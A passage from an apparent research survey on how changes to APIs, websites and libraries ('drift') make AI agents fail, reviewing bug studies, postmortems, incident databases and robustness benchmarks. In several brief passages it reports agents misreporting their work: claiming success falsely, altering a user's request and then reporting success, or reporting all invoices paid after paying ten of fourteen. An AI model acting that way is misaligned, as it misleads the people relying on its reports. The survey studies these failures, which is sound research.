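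It is even less informative about agents in everyday use. Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks and only 37 from finished applications. All the projects were written mainly in Python, had more than 1,000 stars on GitHub (a measure of popularity) and were active in June 2025. The filters removed mistakes by users, such as a badly configured environment, and problems that nobody could reproduce. If a provider changes an API and reverses the change a day later, the filters may well exclude the resulting report as irreproducible.

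Another problem is that the study counts each fault once, however many agents it affected. AutoGen's timeout fault could have affected every agent built on AutoGen whose owner installed the new client library, but it counts the same as a typing mistake in a little-used menu. In a survey of 145 practitioners, about 84% said the list covered the faults they had met, which supports the categories but doesn't measure how often each fault occurs.

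### Bugs in agents instead of frameworks

Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) studied agents more directly in *When Agents Fail*. They annotated 1,268 posts and pieces of code from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums, excluding repositories that belong to the frameworks' developers. They labeled each bug with a type, a root cause and an effect. The table shows the labels most relevant to drift, as percentages of all bugs from each source.

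| Label | Kind of label | Stack Overflow | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement violation | Root cause | 14.1 | 13.0 |
| API limitation | Root cause | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| Reference bug | Type | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Crash | Effect | 60.6 | 47.0 |
| Silent failure | Effect | 1.6 | 5.6 |

A requirement violation is a missing prerequisite, such as a package that a developer never installed, or a conflict between library versions that stopped working together. It is the nearest match to dependency drift, which caused 21.9% of faults in the other study. An API limitation may be an outage or a feature that the library never had. A reference bug points to a deprecated, missing or wrong module. Reference bugs are a bug type and can't be added to the root causes, because each bug has both a type and a cause and would be counted twice.

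Adding the two root causes gives 25% for Stack Overflow and 16% for GitHub. These totals are lower than 38%, but the two studies defined their categories differently, so the difference does not show that agents are less affected by drift than frameworks. Neither classification separates code that used to work from code that never did. Recording this would settle most of the doubtful cases, and developers who report bugs often know whether the code worked before.

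Islam and colleagues suggest that requirement violations are less common on GitHub because finished projects often pin their library versions. The difference between 14.1% and 13.0% is too small to support this. Pinning prevents unexpected library updates, but it has no effect on a web service, which changes for everybody at once.

The number of posts is also a poor measure of change over time. Posts about agent bugs peaked in 2023, and Islam and colleagues mention that developers may have since started asking tools such as ChatGPT instead. The libraries kept changing quickly over the same period. LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, released more than 140 versions in 2024, or about one every two and a half days. Most releases probably broke nothing for most users, but neither study counted harmless releases.

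Another reason silent failures make up a small share of bug reports is that developers can report only the failures they notice. A user who believes an agent's false claim of success, as in the *Experience Rot* tests, has no reason to post a question.

### Postmortems of agent systems

A postmortem is an account of a failure by the people who run the system, usually with a timeline and an explanation. It tends to identify the trigger better than a bug report does. LiteLLM's *Incident Report*, for example, describes a clear case of drift. LiteLLM is a library that programs use to call models from many companies. Each installed copy downloads a price list from the project's public code repository when it starts. A change made that list invalid, and the copies fell back on an older list without warning. For users of older versions, the software then recorded a cost of zero for calls to newer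 models. The maintainers reversed the change after about 20 minutes.

The users had not updated anything, and their calls to the models still worked. An agent that relied on these figures to stay within a budget would have treated the affected calls as free. One postmortem like this proves that drift causes silent failures, but counting them requires a record of every incident in a known system over a known period.

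*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) comes close to providing one. It covers a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs and eight model providers, and that sends its results to its owner through messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents, or one every two and a half days, in which the system failed while all its automatic indicators looked normal. The failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days.

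People noticed about 70% of the incidents by reading the output. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, and nearly all of them passed during most of the incidents. This is partly because Wu chose silent failures, which excludes any that a test had caught.

Wu divides the causes of each incident into three layers. The trigger is the event that started the incident, the amplifier is the design flaw that spread it, and the concealer is whatever kept people from noticing it. In the LiteLLM case, the invalid price list would be the trigger and the missing warning the concealer. Wu groups the incidents by how the error escaped notice, so the groups do not show how many began with drift. The table below instead sorts ten incidents from the paper by trigger.

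| What went wrong | Trigger | Did something outside change? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reported a "platform crisis" that never happened | Malformed character in text from the web | Possibly |
| A monitoring script stopped working for seven days | Invalid characters in the text it read | Possibly |
| Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days | macOS blocked scheduled programs from the disk | Unclear |
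| A component ran without its filter for five days | The system's own installer put a file in an unexpected folder | No |
| Messages had a separator line as their title | The model left out a line of its output | No |
| An evening summary failed two days in a row | The system used up a provider's free quota | No |
| The user received no replies for 13 hours | The agent wrote notes in a file reserved for system commands | No |
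| A new daily job never ran | Nobody added it to the schedule | No |
| The assistant announced a software release that never happened | The system gave the model a list of papers without explaining it | No |
| The assistant told the user to change security settings | The system saved its own alert in the chat history | No |

At most three of the ten incidents began with a change to a supplier's service, a website or a library, and none clearly did. The backup failure came from a default macOS setting, which would count as drift only if an update had introduced it while the system was running.

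Whether the false platform crisis counts as drift depends on what counts as normal input. The malformed character cut a request short, and the system got an error in reply. A logging function then wrote the error message into the data for the next step, where a model looking for patterns produced an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The cause was drift if a site had recently changed how it encoded its text, but if web pages had always contained such characters now and then, it was an old bug that no earlier input had triggered.

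Wu chose these incidents to illustrate different mechanisms, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all 22 were caused by drift. All the postmortems are public, so independent researchers could classify the rest by trigger. That would also address another weakness, which is that Wu and Anthropic's Claude did the classification and also operate the system.

The collection leaves out failures that nobody had found by the time it closed. For example, a failure that began on 15 April and stayed silent for 60 days would have been found on 14 June, too late to be included. Long silences are therefore probably more common than the 22 incidents suggest. The 70% figure, however, may be higher than usual because, as Wu acknowledges, this system had a very attentive owner.

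Past incidents were also a poor guide to new ones. For each of the first 15 incidents, Wu checked the system's automatic audit as it stood beforehand. It could not have fully prevented any of them, and in 12 cases it had never covered the relevant kind of problem. The checks added afterwards would block at least half of the possible repeats in 13 of the 15 cases. An agent's owner who prepares only for the kinds of drift in existing records will probably also miss new kinds.

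### Incidents at large providers

Large companies have many more incidents to study. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analyzed all 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. They assigned each incident to one of four categories:

| Category | Incidents | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
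| Inference engine (the software that runs the models) | 94 | Timeouts, exhausted resources |
| Infrastructure | 31 | Faulty machines, wrong deployment templates |
| Model configuration | 25 | Missing or wrong request headers |
| Operations | 6 | Problems during releases, badly set alerts |

No category covers a change by an outside party. When an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one mentioned first in the incident summary. Under this rule, two summaries of the same failure could fall into different categories if one started with an outside change and the other with the timeout that followed.

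The error codes suggest a more basic reason why drift is missing, which is that providers have no incident to record when a service correctly rejects an outdated request. Every incident involved a code for a server fault, a timeout, too many requests or a failed earlier request. None involved code 400 or 404, the usual responses to a request with an invalid parameter or an address that no longer exists. If a customer's agent keeps sending a parameter that the service has retired, the agent fails even though the service is working as intended.

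Automatic monitoring detected 115 of the 156 incidents (74%), while people noticed most of the failures in Wu's study. These results are compatible because server errors set off alarms, and Wu included only failures that set off none. In 75 of the Microsoft incidents, engineers only monitored the fault because it was temporary or fixed itself. A renamed parameter does not fix itself, so even an excellent record of temporary faults is weak evidence about drift.

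Google has a much longer record for an older kind of system. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, reviewed outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, a chain of programs that repeatedly trains models on new data. Most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with running one system across many computers. McGlohon, in *Demystifying ML in Production*, gives the figures from 15 years of postmortems, with 30% of outages inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems.

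These percentages come from two separate yes-or-no questions, so the remaining 30% is not a third category. Neither question covers changes outside the pipeline. McGlohon's list of usual causes includes releases that engineers had not properly validated and unexpected interactions between systems, and either could involve a dependency that changed. This history is a reason to look beyond the model when an agent fails, but it predates agents that choose their own tool calls.

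### Public databases of AI incidents

Public databases cover far more organizations, but they rely mostly on news stories and contain little technical detail. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public and experts. MIT researchers run a tracker that uses a language model to classify every incident in the database. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident overview*, about half the incidents were intentional, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved was making deepfake videos.

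According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, MIT's scheme describes the cause of an incident by who or what was responsible (a human, an AI or something else), whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. If the invoice agent paid only 10 of 14 bills because the supplier had split its list over two pages, the entry would probably read "AI, unintentional, post-deployment". A chatbot that invented a court case would get the same labels, even though nothing around it had changed.

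The wider categories are not much help in estimating how often drift causes failures either. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 35% of incidents under malicious actors (57% for 2025 alone) and 22% under safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems. Failures from drift would presumably fall in the second group, together with every other malfunction.

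The MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline* shows that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. The fall is not evidence that AI systems became more robust, because reports of fraud and of fake video, voices and images grew quickly over the same years. That growth would have lowered the share even if the number of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness had risen.

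The database also has a scheme for technical causes. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page (the letters stand for goals, methods and failures) gives concept drift, which would cover a new refund rule, as an example of a cause. The page displays only the five most common causes, which are these for the causes that annotators considered nearly certain:

| Cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 |
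| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 |
| Distributional bias | 39 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 |

Concept drift is not among the top causes, so it is a nearly certain cause of at most 36 incidents and a probable cause of at most 15. These limits are too loose to be very useful. Some drift may also be counted in the largest group, because a model that fails on new kinds of input has failed to generalize. None of the top causes refers to a changed API, website or library.

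Most of the labels describe older systems. Autonomous driving is the most common goal in the classified incidents, with 37, followed by face recognition with 24 and chatbots with 18. A self-driving car can encounter a changed road layout, but a supplier renaming an API field doesn't break it.

Annotators also have to infer most causes from the outside, and Pittaras and McGregor explain in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* that outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed. In their first 41 incidents, annotators marked 51% of their labels as only potential and gave each incident an average of nearly four technical causes. Under their method, annotators start with the system's purpose, look up earlier incidents with the same purpose, and use their causes as a guide. If nobody has labeled an earlier case as drift, annotators have less reason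 to consider drift in the next one.

Other collections also focus on harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 incidents had labels from a separate scheme for types of harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most arose from how people used the systems and usually harmed people other than the users. Neither collection would be likely to include a failure such as a late payment to a parts supplier.

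### How reporting changes the apparent share of drift

A record of drift exists only if someone notices the failure, finds the cause and decides to write it down. Other failures need the same steps but may pass them more or less easily. Let f be drift's true share of failures, and let r be the chance that a drift failure is recorded divided by the chance for any other failure. The share that appears in the records is

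g = rf / (rf + 1 − f).

If drift causes 40% of failures but each one is a tenth as likely to be recorded as other failures, drift makes up 6% of the records. Similarly, the 38% share found in agent projects would mean an actual share of 17% if drift faults were three times as likely to be reported as other faults, or 65% if they were a third as likely. No study has measured this relative likelihood, r, and it probably differs a good deal between kinds of record.

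In bug trackers, r may be above one for loud changes. A library update that stops everybody from installing a framework attracts reports within hours, while a rare logic error may go unreported for months. For silent changes, r is probably far below one. The invoice agent's email says it has paid everything, and the finance team may learn otherwise only when the supplier complains. Even then, they may record a late payment without finding out that the website had changed.

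News value strongly affects which incidents reach public databases. A journalist is more likely to write about a deepfake of a politician than about an agent that used last year's tax rate. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, voluntary reporting causes some sampling bias, and reports vary in quality. Pittaras and McGregor contrast this with aviation, where investigators publish their findings and the law has long required operators to report incidents.

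Companies also choose what to reveal about their own failures. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's account of three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. In it, Anthropic says it does not usually share this much technical detail but made an exception because the problems were so extensive and complex. Microsoft keeps its raw incident data confidential. Both companies have reputations to protect, but they also have engineers who can trace a fault. A small firm with one agent may have no time to investigate a failure and nowhere to publish what it finds.

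None of these sources records how many agents are in use, how often they run or how many changes they encounter, so even complete reporting of failures would not show how often drift causes them. If reports doubled next year, drift might have become more damaging, or twice as many companies might be using agents. An evaluation that weighted kinds of drift by these shares would have the same distortions.

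### What a useful record would contain

Wu proposes that agent incident reports also state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. This proposal builds on an earlier one by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan for what such reports should contain. To measure drift, a record would also need to establish that the agent had worked before and that a particular change broke it. The table gives an invented example of a full record for the invoice agent.

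| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Last correct run | 1 September | The agent used to work |
| First wrong run | 1 October | When the change must have started to matter |
| Change | On 3 September the supplier limited its list to ten invoices per page | The trigger |
| Who made it and why | The supplier, to make the page load faster | Benign drift, not an attack |
| Versions of model, harness and libraries | The same in both runs | The company did not cause the failure itself |
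| Test of the cause | The agent pays all 14 invoices on a saved copy of the old page, in five runs out of five | The change made the difference |
| Result | The agent paid ten and reported success | It carried on wrongly instead of stopping |
| Time until someone noticed | 19 days | How silent the failure was |
| Who noticed | The supplier, who sent a reminder | Which checks failed |
| Runs since testing | Seven, one of them wrong | The failure rate |
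| Certainty about the cause | Known | Whether to count it as confirmed |

The dates alone would resolve many doubtful cases in the bug studies. For example, if crewAI could never be installed on a Windows machine, the field for the last correct run would be empty, and nobody would count the fault as drift. The certainty field follows the GMF scheme, which separates known causes from potential ones. Without this field, people filling in the form may leave out a suspected change or present a guess as fact.

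The test of the cause is the hardest field to fill in because it requires several runs and a saved copy of the old page or library version. If no old version is available, as may happen with a bank's API, the company can still compare the logs from before and after the change, but it should mark the cause as potential.

A record of failures also omits the changes that an agent handled well. Suppose a supplier changes its website six times in a year and the agent fails once. The incident file contains only the change that caused the failure, so the agent appears to fail whenever the site changes. To find that it handled five of the six changes, the company needs a separate log of all changes. It could build one by saving each tool schema and web page when the agent runs and comparing it with the previous copy.

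Most companies would have to pool their records to get a useful rate. An agent that runs once a month and goes a year without failing could still have a failure rate as high as 22% per run, because an agent with that rate would complete 12 runs without a failure about one time in 20. If 100 companies with similar agents reported 1,200 runs without a failure, the same calculation would put the upper limit at 0.25%. Companies could share such totals without publishing confidential details. However, the calculation assumes that failures are independent, and drift often breaks this assumption. When a bank changes its payment API, the agents of all its customers can fail in the same week. Each record should therefore identify the change precisely enough for an analyst to see when 50 failures came from the same API change.

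## What agent evaluations test now and what they leave out

Researchers have tested how agents cope with benign drift such as changed APIs, redesigned websites and outdated skills, but standard benchmarks tend to neglect it. Many keep the agent's surroundings fixed, and when something changes anyway, the maintainers usually repair or remove the affected tasks. General robustness tests disturb the surroundings, but mostly with temporary faults such as timeouts.

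### How many benchmarks include change

Published comparisons of benchmarks support the claim, with some reservations. Bai and colleagues compared StressWeb with 12 other web benchmarks, and by their criteria none of the 12 allows controlled changes to its websites. *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares its benchmark with nine others for tool use, six of which have tools whose answers do not vary over time. Both teams were introducing a benchmark to fill the gap, and they chose which others to list. The StressWeb comparison leaves out *TimeWarp* and *OpenApps*, both of which vary the design of their sites or apps.

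*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews tests of whether agents behave safely. It finds that robustness is the only category of risk with no benchmark devoted mainly to it. Some benchmarks partly cover robustness, such as AgentDojo, which measures how much an attack reduces an agent's success at its ordinary tasks. But the review discusses robustness in terms of reworded inputs, errors that spread through a plan, and unsafe actions based on invented facts, so its finding is only indirect evidence about whether benchmarks test for changed APIs and websites.

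These comparisons cover only benchmarks, so they do not show whether system cards (developers' reports on their tests of new models) or government guidance on evaluation focuses more on attacks than on benign change.

### Why benchmarks freeze their surroundings

Freezing the test environment makes it possible to compare agents tested a month apart without website changes affecting their scores. Mind2Web scores agents on saved copies of web pages. WebArena runs its own websites in containers, which package a program together with the software it needs. *MCPMark* (2025), a benchmark for tool use, resets everything after each run so that the next one starts under identical conditions. Agents tested this way never encounter changes made after the copy. *WebForge* (2026) argues that no existing benchmark is at once highly realistic, reproducible and easy to scale up.

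Freezing is often incomplete, because tasks still depend on things outside the container. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line. Although reviewers had checked the tasks extensively before release, the audit found defects in 28 of them. In 12 of those tasks (13% of the benchmark), the defects involved later changes to software packages, public APIs or web content. The audit detects drift by rerunning each task's known solution, so it would miss a change that breaks only other valid solutions.

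The maintainers repaired these tasks by removing the changing dependency where possible and pinning it to a fixed version otherwise. Like replacing expired web tasks, this keeps the scores fair but removes the changes from the test. Some of the 12 changes might have made good test cases, since real maintainers made them for their own reasons.

### What live benchmarks give up

A live benchmark tests agents on real websites or services, which change over time as they do for a deployed agent, but its scores are harder to reproduce and its tasks need regular upkeep. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a report on agents that operate web browsers, revised 270 of the 609 tasks in WebTailBench to update old dates and clarify the wording.

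Some live benchmarks reduce this work by choosing tasks that rarely expire. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) favors tasks that do not depend on the date or on any single website, and promises regular manual checks of 23 web addresses and 20 tasks. This should keep the benchmark valid for longer, but its tasks are less exposed to drift than those of an agent that has to use one particular supplier's site.

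Yin and colleagues instead handle changing answers by producing the correct answer at test time. Their benchmark has 101 tasks that use 260 real tools, and each task has a detailed plan that people have checked. One agent follows the plan while the agent under test works out its own solution, and a language model then compares the two results. If an exchange rate changes overnight, both agents get the new rate, so the correct answer stays current. Revising the plans took about 120 hours of expert work, or more than an hour per task.

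This method handles changing data but not changing interfaces. If a provider renames a tool, the plan may stop working until somebody repairs it. The agent under test also receives the current tool descriptions, so the benchmark doesn't show what would happen if the agent relied on old ones.

Repeating a live benchmark every few months would not isolate the effect of drift either. Ishmam and Marino point out that websites take a long time to change meaningfully, that the correct answers may change in the meantime, and that anti-bot measures interfere with testing. If an agent's score falls from one year to the next, the cause could be changes to the websites, changes to the correct answers, or anti-bot measures.

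### Near-perfect robustness scores on a narrow test

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, deliberately varied the surroundings of agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Their robustness score is

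R = min(A_changed / A_original, 1),

where A is the share of tasks completed. An agent that drops from 80% to 76% scores 0.95. The score cannot exceed 1, so an agent that improves after a change gets the same score as one that is unaffected.

To measure robustness to faults, the researchers gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault. Of these faults, 90% were timeouts, server errors, network failures or rate-limit errors. The rest were incomplete, malformed or empty responses.

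To measure robustness to changes in the environment, they altered the format of the tools and their results. In τ-bench, for example, they renamed the field `flight_number` to `flightNumber`, changed a departure time from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM, and wrapped the response in an extra outer layer. On GAIA they also changed the format of the questions, such as how dates were written.

Most models scored close to 1 on both measures in τ-bench, and scores on GAIA were also high. Rewording the user's instructions reduced several models' performance more than either kind of disturbance did.

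The design of the test helps explain these scores. According to the published pseudocode, the software that creates a fault also retries the call up to three times before the agent sees anything. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail for 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of faults. If the experiments followed this code, an agent tested at a 20% fault rate saw a fault in only about 2% of its calls (0.20 × 10.5%) and had about an 81% chance of seeing none in a ten-call task.

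The format changes were also easy to detect. The tool definitions changed along with the tools, so the agent could read the new names before making a call. None of the changes gave an existing field a new meaning, for example by switching the amount in the same field from dollars to euros. However, *Experience Rot* found in its tests that an agent with an old procedure in its memory can fail even when the current definition is in its prompt.

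Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that schema migrations, API version changes and shifting document layouts are "not yet represented" in their tests, and they call for benchmarks that can generate such changes. Their results are good evidence that recent models can read a familiar value in a new format, but provide little evidence of how those models handle the changes that have caused the most trouble in other experiments.

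### Temporary faults, attacks and drift in web tests

Two tests of web agents, WAREX and StressWeb, report much larger losses. Only some of their disturbances resemble drift, so their overall results can't be used to estimate its effect.

In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a proxy (a program that relays web traffic) between the agent and the websites. The proxy can delay a page or replace it with an error without changing the agent or the benchmark. They ran GPT-4o, which is now old, on 660 tasks from WebArena, 112 from REAL and all 643 from WebVoyager. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. For the last column, they told the agent to refresh the page when it met a temporary error.

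| Benchmark | No fault | Server error | Network error | Network error, with advice to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| WebVoyager | 42.0 | 30.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 |

On WebVoyager, this advice recovered almost the entire loss from network errors, which was possible only because the faults were temporary.

Kara and colleagues also tested another temporary fault by delaying the scripts that make a page interactive. In a separate test, they displayed a pop-up that promised free bitcoin and led to an unrelated site. GPT-4o clicked it in 109 of 112 tasks, but the pop-up is an attack rather than drift. Kara and colleagues criticize benchmarks for freezing their sites' layouts, but none of their experiments includes a redesign.

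StressWeb comes closer to testing drift. The table groups StressWeb's disturbances by the kind of event they resemble and gives the average share of checkpoints that the eight models passed.

| Disturbance | What it resembles | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 54.3% |
| Cluttered page code | Drift | 49.8% |
| Clicks and typing that fail at random | Temporary fault | 46.1% |
| Moved, resized and rotated elements | Drift | 45.8% |
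| Pop-up windows that interrupt the task | Drift if the site adds them permanently | 43.0% |
| Double click required, with a notice | Drift, but rare in practice | 31.3% |
| Double click required, without a notice | Drift, but rare in practice | 26.2% |

The order of the rows depends partly on how strong Bai and colleagues made each disturbance. They made actions fail 35% of the time, for example, and a lower rate would presumably have done less damage. They also applied each disturbance separately, whereas a real redesign might move the buttons, rebuild the code and add a pop-up at once.

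### Failures that retrying can and cannot fix

Retrying works on temporary faults but not on drift. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, separate such cases by deciding in advance whether a task can still succeed:

- **Retry:** no necessary tool is permanently blocked, so the agent can use its original route despite occasional faults.
- **Switch:** one tool is blocked for the whole task, but another can do the same job.
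- **Stop:** every workable route is blocked, so the agent should refer the task to a person.

Without this separation, luck can distort the results. An agent that retries blindly looks robust if the fault happens to clear, and a sensible decision may still end in failure if the fault persists.

Each call to a tool that wasn't blocked could also suffer one of nine temporary faults. One is called "schema drift", but unlike a real schema change, it soon passes. The software never makes the same tool fail this way more than twice in a row, so a third attempt gets through. The blocked tools model drift better because they resemble an endpoint that a provider has closed.

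Chen, Nguyen and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with and without faults on ten sets of tasks, mostly in customer service. Each call had a 40% chance of a fault, with a limit of five faults per task. Success rates fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points, though some of the smallest drops could be noise. In a separate, milder test with a 5% chance of a fault per call, the small model Qwen3-4B completed 53.2% of a set of shop tasks, compared with about 64% without faults.

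*Bench2Robust* distinguishes recoverable failures from unrecoverable ones, where the agent should stop, but it uses the unrecoverable ones only for training and reports scores only for the recoverable ones. The existing benchmarks give credit for completed tasks, so an agent that correctly stops would score no better than one that fails. For example, the invoice agent should stop if a bank endpoint closes without a replacement, but a test of completed tasks would count that as a failure.

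### Whether more capable models adapt

One view is that drift is a maintenance problem, because a capable model can adjust to a new page or schema and developers can fix whatever is left, as they do for other software. The near-perfect scores for changes of format support this view, as do some results from *Bench2Robust*, which tested four models from the same family. The table shows completion rates for a set of shop tasks and for multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

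| Model | Shop, no faults | Shop, with faults | BFCL, no faults | BFCL, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.9 | 25.2 | 31.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0 | 41.9 | 26.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.2 | 49.1 | 39.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7 | 58.8 | 59.5 | 26.0 |

On the shop tasks, the models did about equally well without faults, but when faults occurred the largest kept 81% of its score and the smallest only 35%. On BFCL, larger models did not hold up better, and the largest and smallest both lost more than half of their scores. The 4B model was a variant trained to reason at length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

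It is unclear whether newer models degrade less. In the GAIA tests by Rabanser and colleagues, robustness was one of the few measures that rose noticeably over successive releases. In StressWeb, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, kept 78% of its original score when averaged over six disturbances, while GPT-5.2, released that December, kept 71%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest original score of the eight models but kept the most, 81%. None of these studies includes the strongest models now available, which may do better.

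Training and better instructions can also help agents recover from faults. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B notes on which tools could replace each other and how often recovery had worked, and its success rate under faults rose from 20.1% to 36.9% without retraining. In a later version of their paper, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026) fine-tuned a small model on examples of recovery from web failures, which raised its recovery rate by a relative 88.9%. Both results mostly concern temporary faults, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement would carry over to drift.

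Rabanser and colleagues answer the broader objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be reliable, but current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Of two agents with the same success rate, one may fail on a known group of tasks while the other fails unpredictably. A company can route the known group to its staff, but it can't do the same with failures it can't predict.

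The maintenance argument is also weak because developers can fix only the failures they know about. It works well when a closed endpoint stops the agent with an error, but badly when the agent receives wrong values in the right format. The agents in *RITE* noticed and tried to address at most 34% of such cases.

### When the workaround does harm

Stopping is sometimes better than adapting to a change. *Beyond Perfect APIs* found that models that could not complete a task sometimes kept trying, changed the user's request, and then reported success. If the supplier's site no longer offered a part in the requested size, an agent that behaved this way might order a different size and describe the order as complete.

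Retrying can also repeat an action that has already worked. *UndoBench* (2026) tests what agents do when a service carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost, and reports severe duplicate side effects. Its main experiments used two small Llama models, so the rate may be lower for stronger ones. A lost confirmation is usually a temporary fault, but drift can have the same effect. If the bank changes the format of its confirmations and the invoice agent's harness no longer recognizes them, the agent may send the payment again. It will face the same problem after every payment until somebody updates the harness.

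When an agent pays a supplier twice, a benchmark detects the error only if it checks for unwanted effects as well as the intended one. If it checks only whether the supplier received the money, it will count the double payment as a success.

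## How an evaluation could sample drift

A company that relies on an agent needs to know how many drift failures to expect each month. A benchmark score can't answer this alone, because the answer also depends on how many things the agent relies on and how often they change. The expected number of failures per month is

F = Σ n_k λ_k q_k,

where n_k is the number of dependencies of kind k, λ_k is the average number of changes to each one per month, and q_k is the chance that a change makes the agent fail.

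Suppose the company extends the invoice agent to more suppliers and banks. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Dependency | Number | Changes to each per month | Chance that a change causes a failure | Failures per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIs | 20 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Websites | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | | 0.27 |

The agent would fail about three times a year, although each API changes only once every 20 months. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − e^(−12 × 0.27), or 96%.

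The formula counts the changes that break the agent, not the wrong runs that follow. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (2023) cites research in which developers took a median of two weeks to react to an API change and nearly a month or more to adapt to it. If an agent runs once a day, one breaking change could cause 30 wrong runs in a month, and a silent error may last longer.

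λ and q must refer to the same set of changes. Counting every reworded description gives a higher λ and a lower q than counting only breaking changes. Either method can give the right total, but multiplying the rate of all changes by the failure chance for breaking changes would greatly overstate the risk.

### Why shared dependencies matter

Suppose 100 companies run this agent. The expected total is 27 failures a month, whether or not the agents share dependencies. If the failures are independent, the total will usually be between about 17 and 37. But if all 100 agents use the same APIs and websites, and each harmful change breaks every agent, about 76% of months will have no failures and the rest will have at least 100. A support firm with enough staff for 27 failures a month would then be understaffed in every month that had failures.

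Shared dependencies are common in ordinary software. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, one of which found that the most popular versions of some Java libraries had over 30,000 client projects each. Many dependencies are also indirect, used only through another library. In a study of JavaScript packages, 57.8% of the breaking changes that showed up in client programs came from indirect dependencies. A company that counts only the libraries its developers chose will set n too low.

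One event can also look like many changes. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared successive releases of MCP servers and found that one server had added two arguments to 37 of its tools. Counting by tool would give 37 changes, but the risks to an agent that used several of those tools would not be independent.

### How often APIs and libraries change

Published studies give very different values of λ, partly because they count different things.

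| Event | Approximate rate per month |
|---|---|
| A team makes a breaking change to its API | 0.17–0.33 |
| An MCP server withdraws a package or an endpoint | At least 0.014 |
| A working remote MCP server stops working | 0.13 |
| A popular or official MCP server package has a new release | 2 |

The first row comes from interviews with 17 practitioners in *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023). They made breaking changes only once every three to six months, to give the API's users time to prepare, except when a bug fix or migration was urgent. At these rates, the 20 APIs in the invented example would cause 0.67 to 1.33 failures a month if q stayed at 0.2. But q would probably be lower for an agent that uses only two or three functions of each API.

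For the second row, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) analyzed 11 months of records from the public registry of MCP servers. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 15.7% had withdrawn a package or an endpoint. Dividing by 11 gives about 0.014 a month, which is a minimum for these servers because many had been in the registry for less than 11 months. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so its data doesn't show renamed parameters. However, 59% of servers had only one version, and including them lowers the minimum to 0.006. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day, so a constant monthly rate describes new servers poorly.

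The third row uses weekly checks from *MCPEvol-Bench*. The share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. Some owners had probably abandoned their servers, and a bank's API should last much longer. In a separate collection of 515 servers, 54.6% of the original tools had changed or disappeared by the latest version.

The last row, from Ameur and colleagues, covers 1,856 releases of 45 packages over 21 months. They then compared 565 pairs of successive releases from a sample. The 337 pairs from official servers contained 24 tool changes that might break old calls, while the 228 pairs from other developers' popular servers contained 593. These rates differ so much that an average over both groups would not represent either one.

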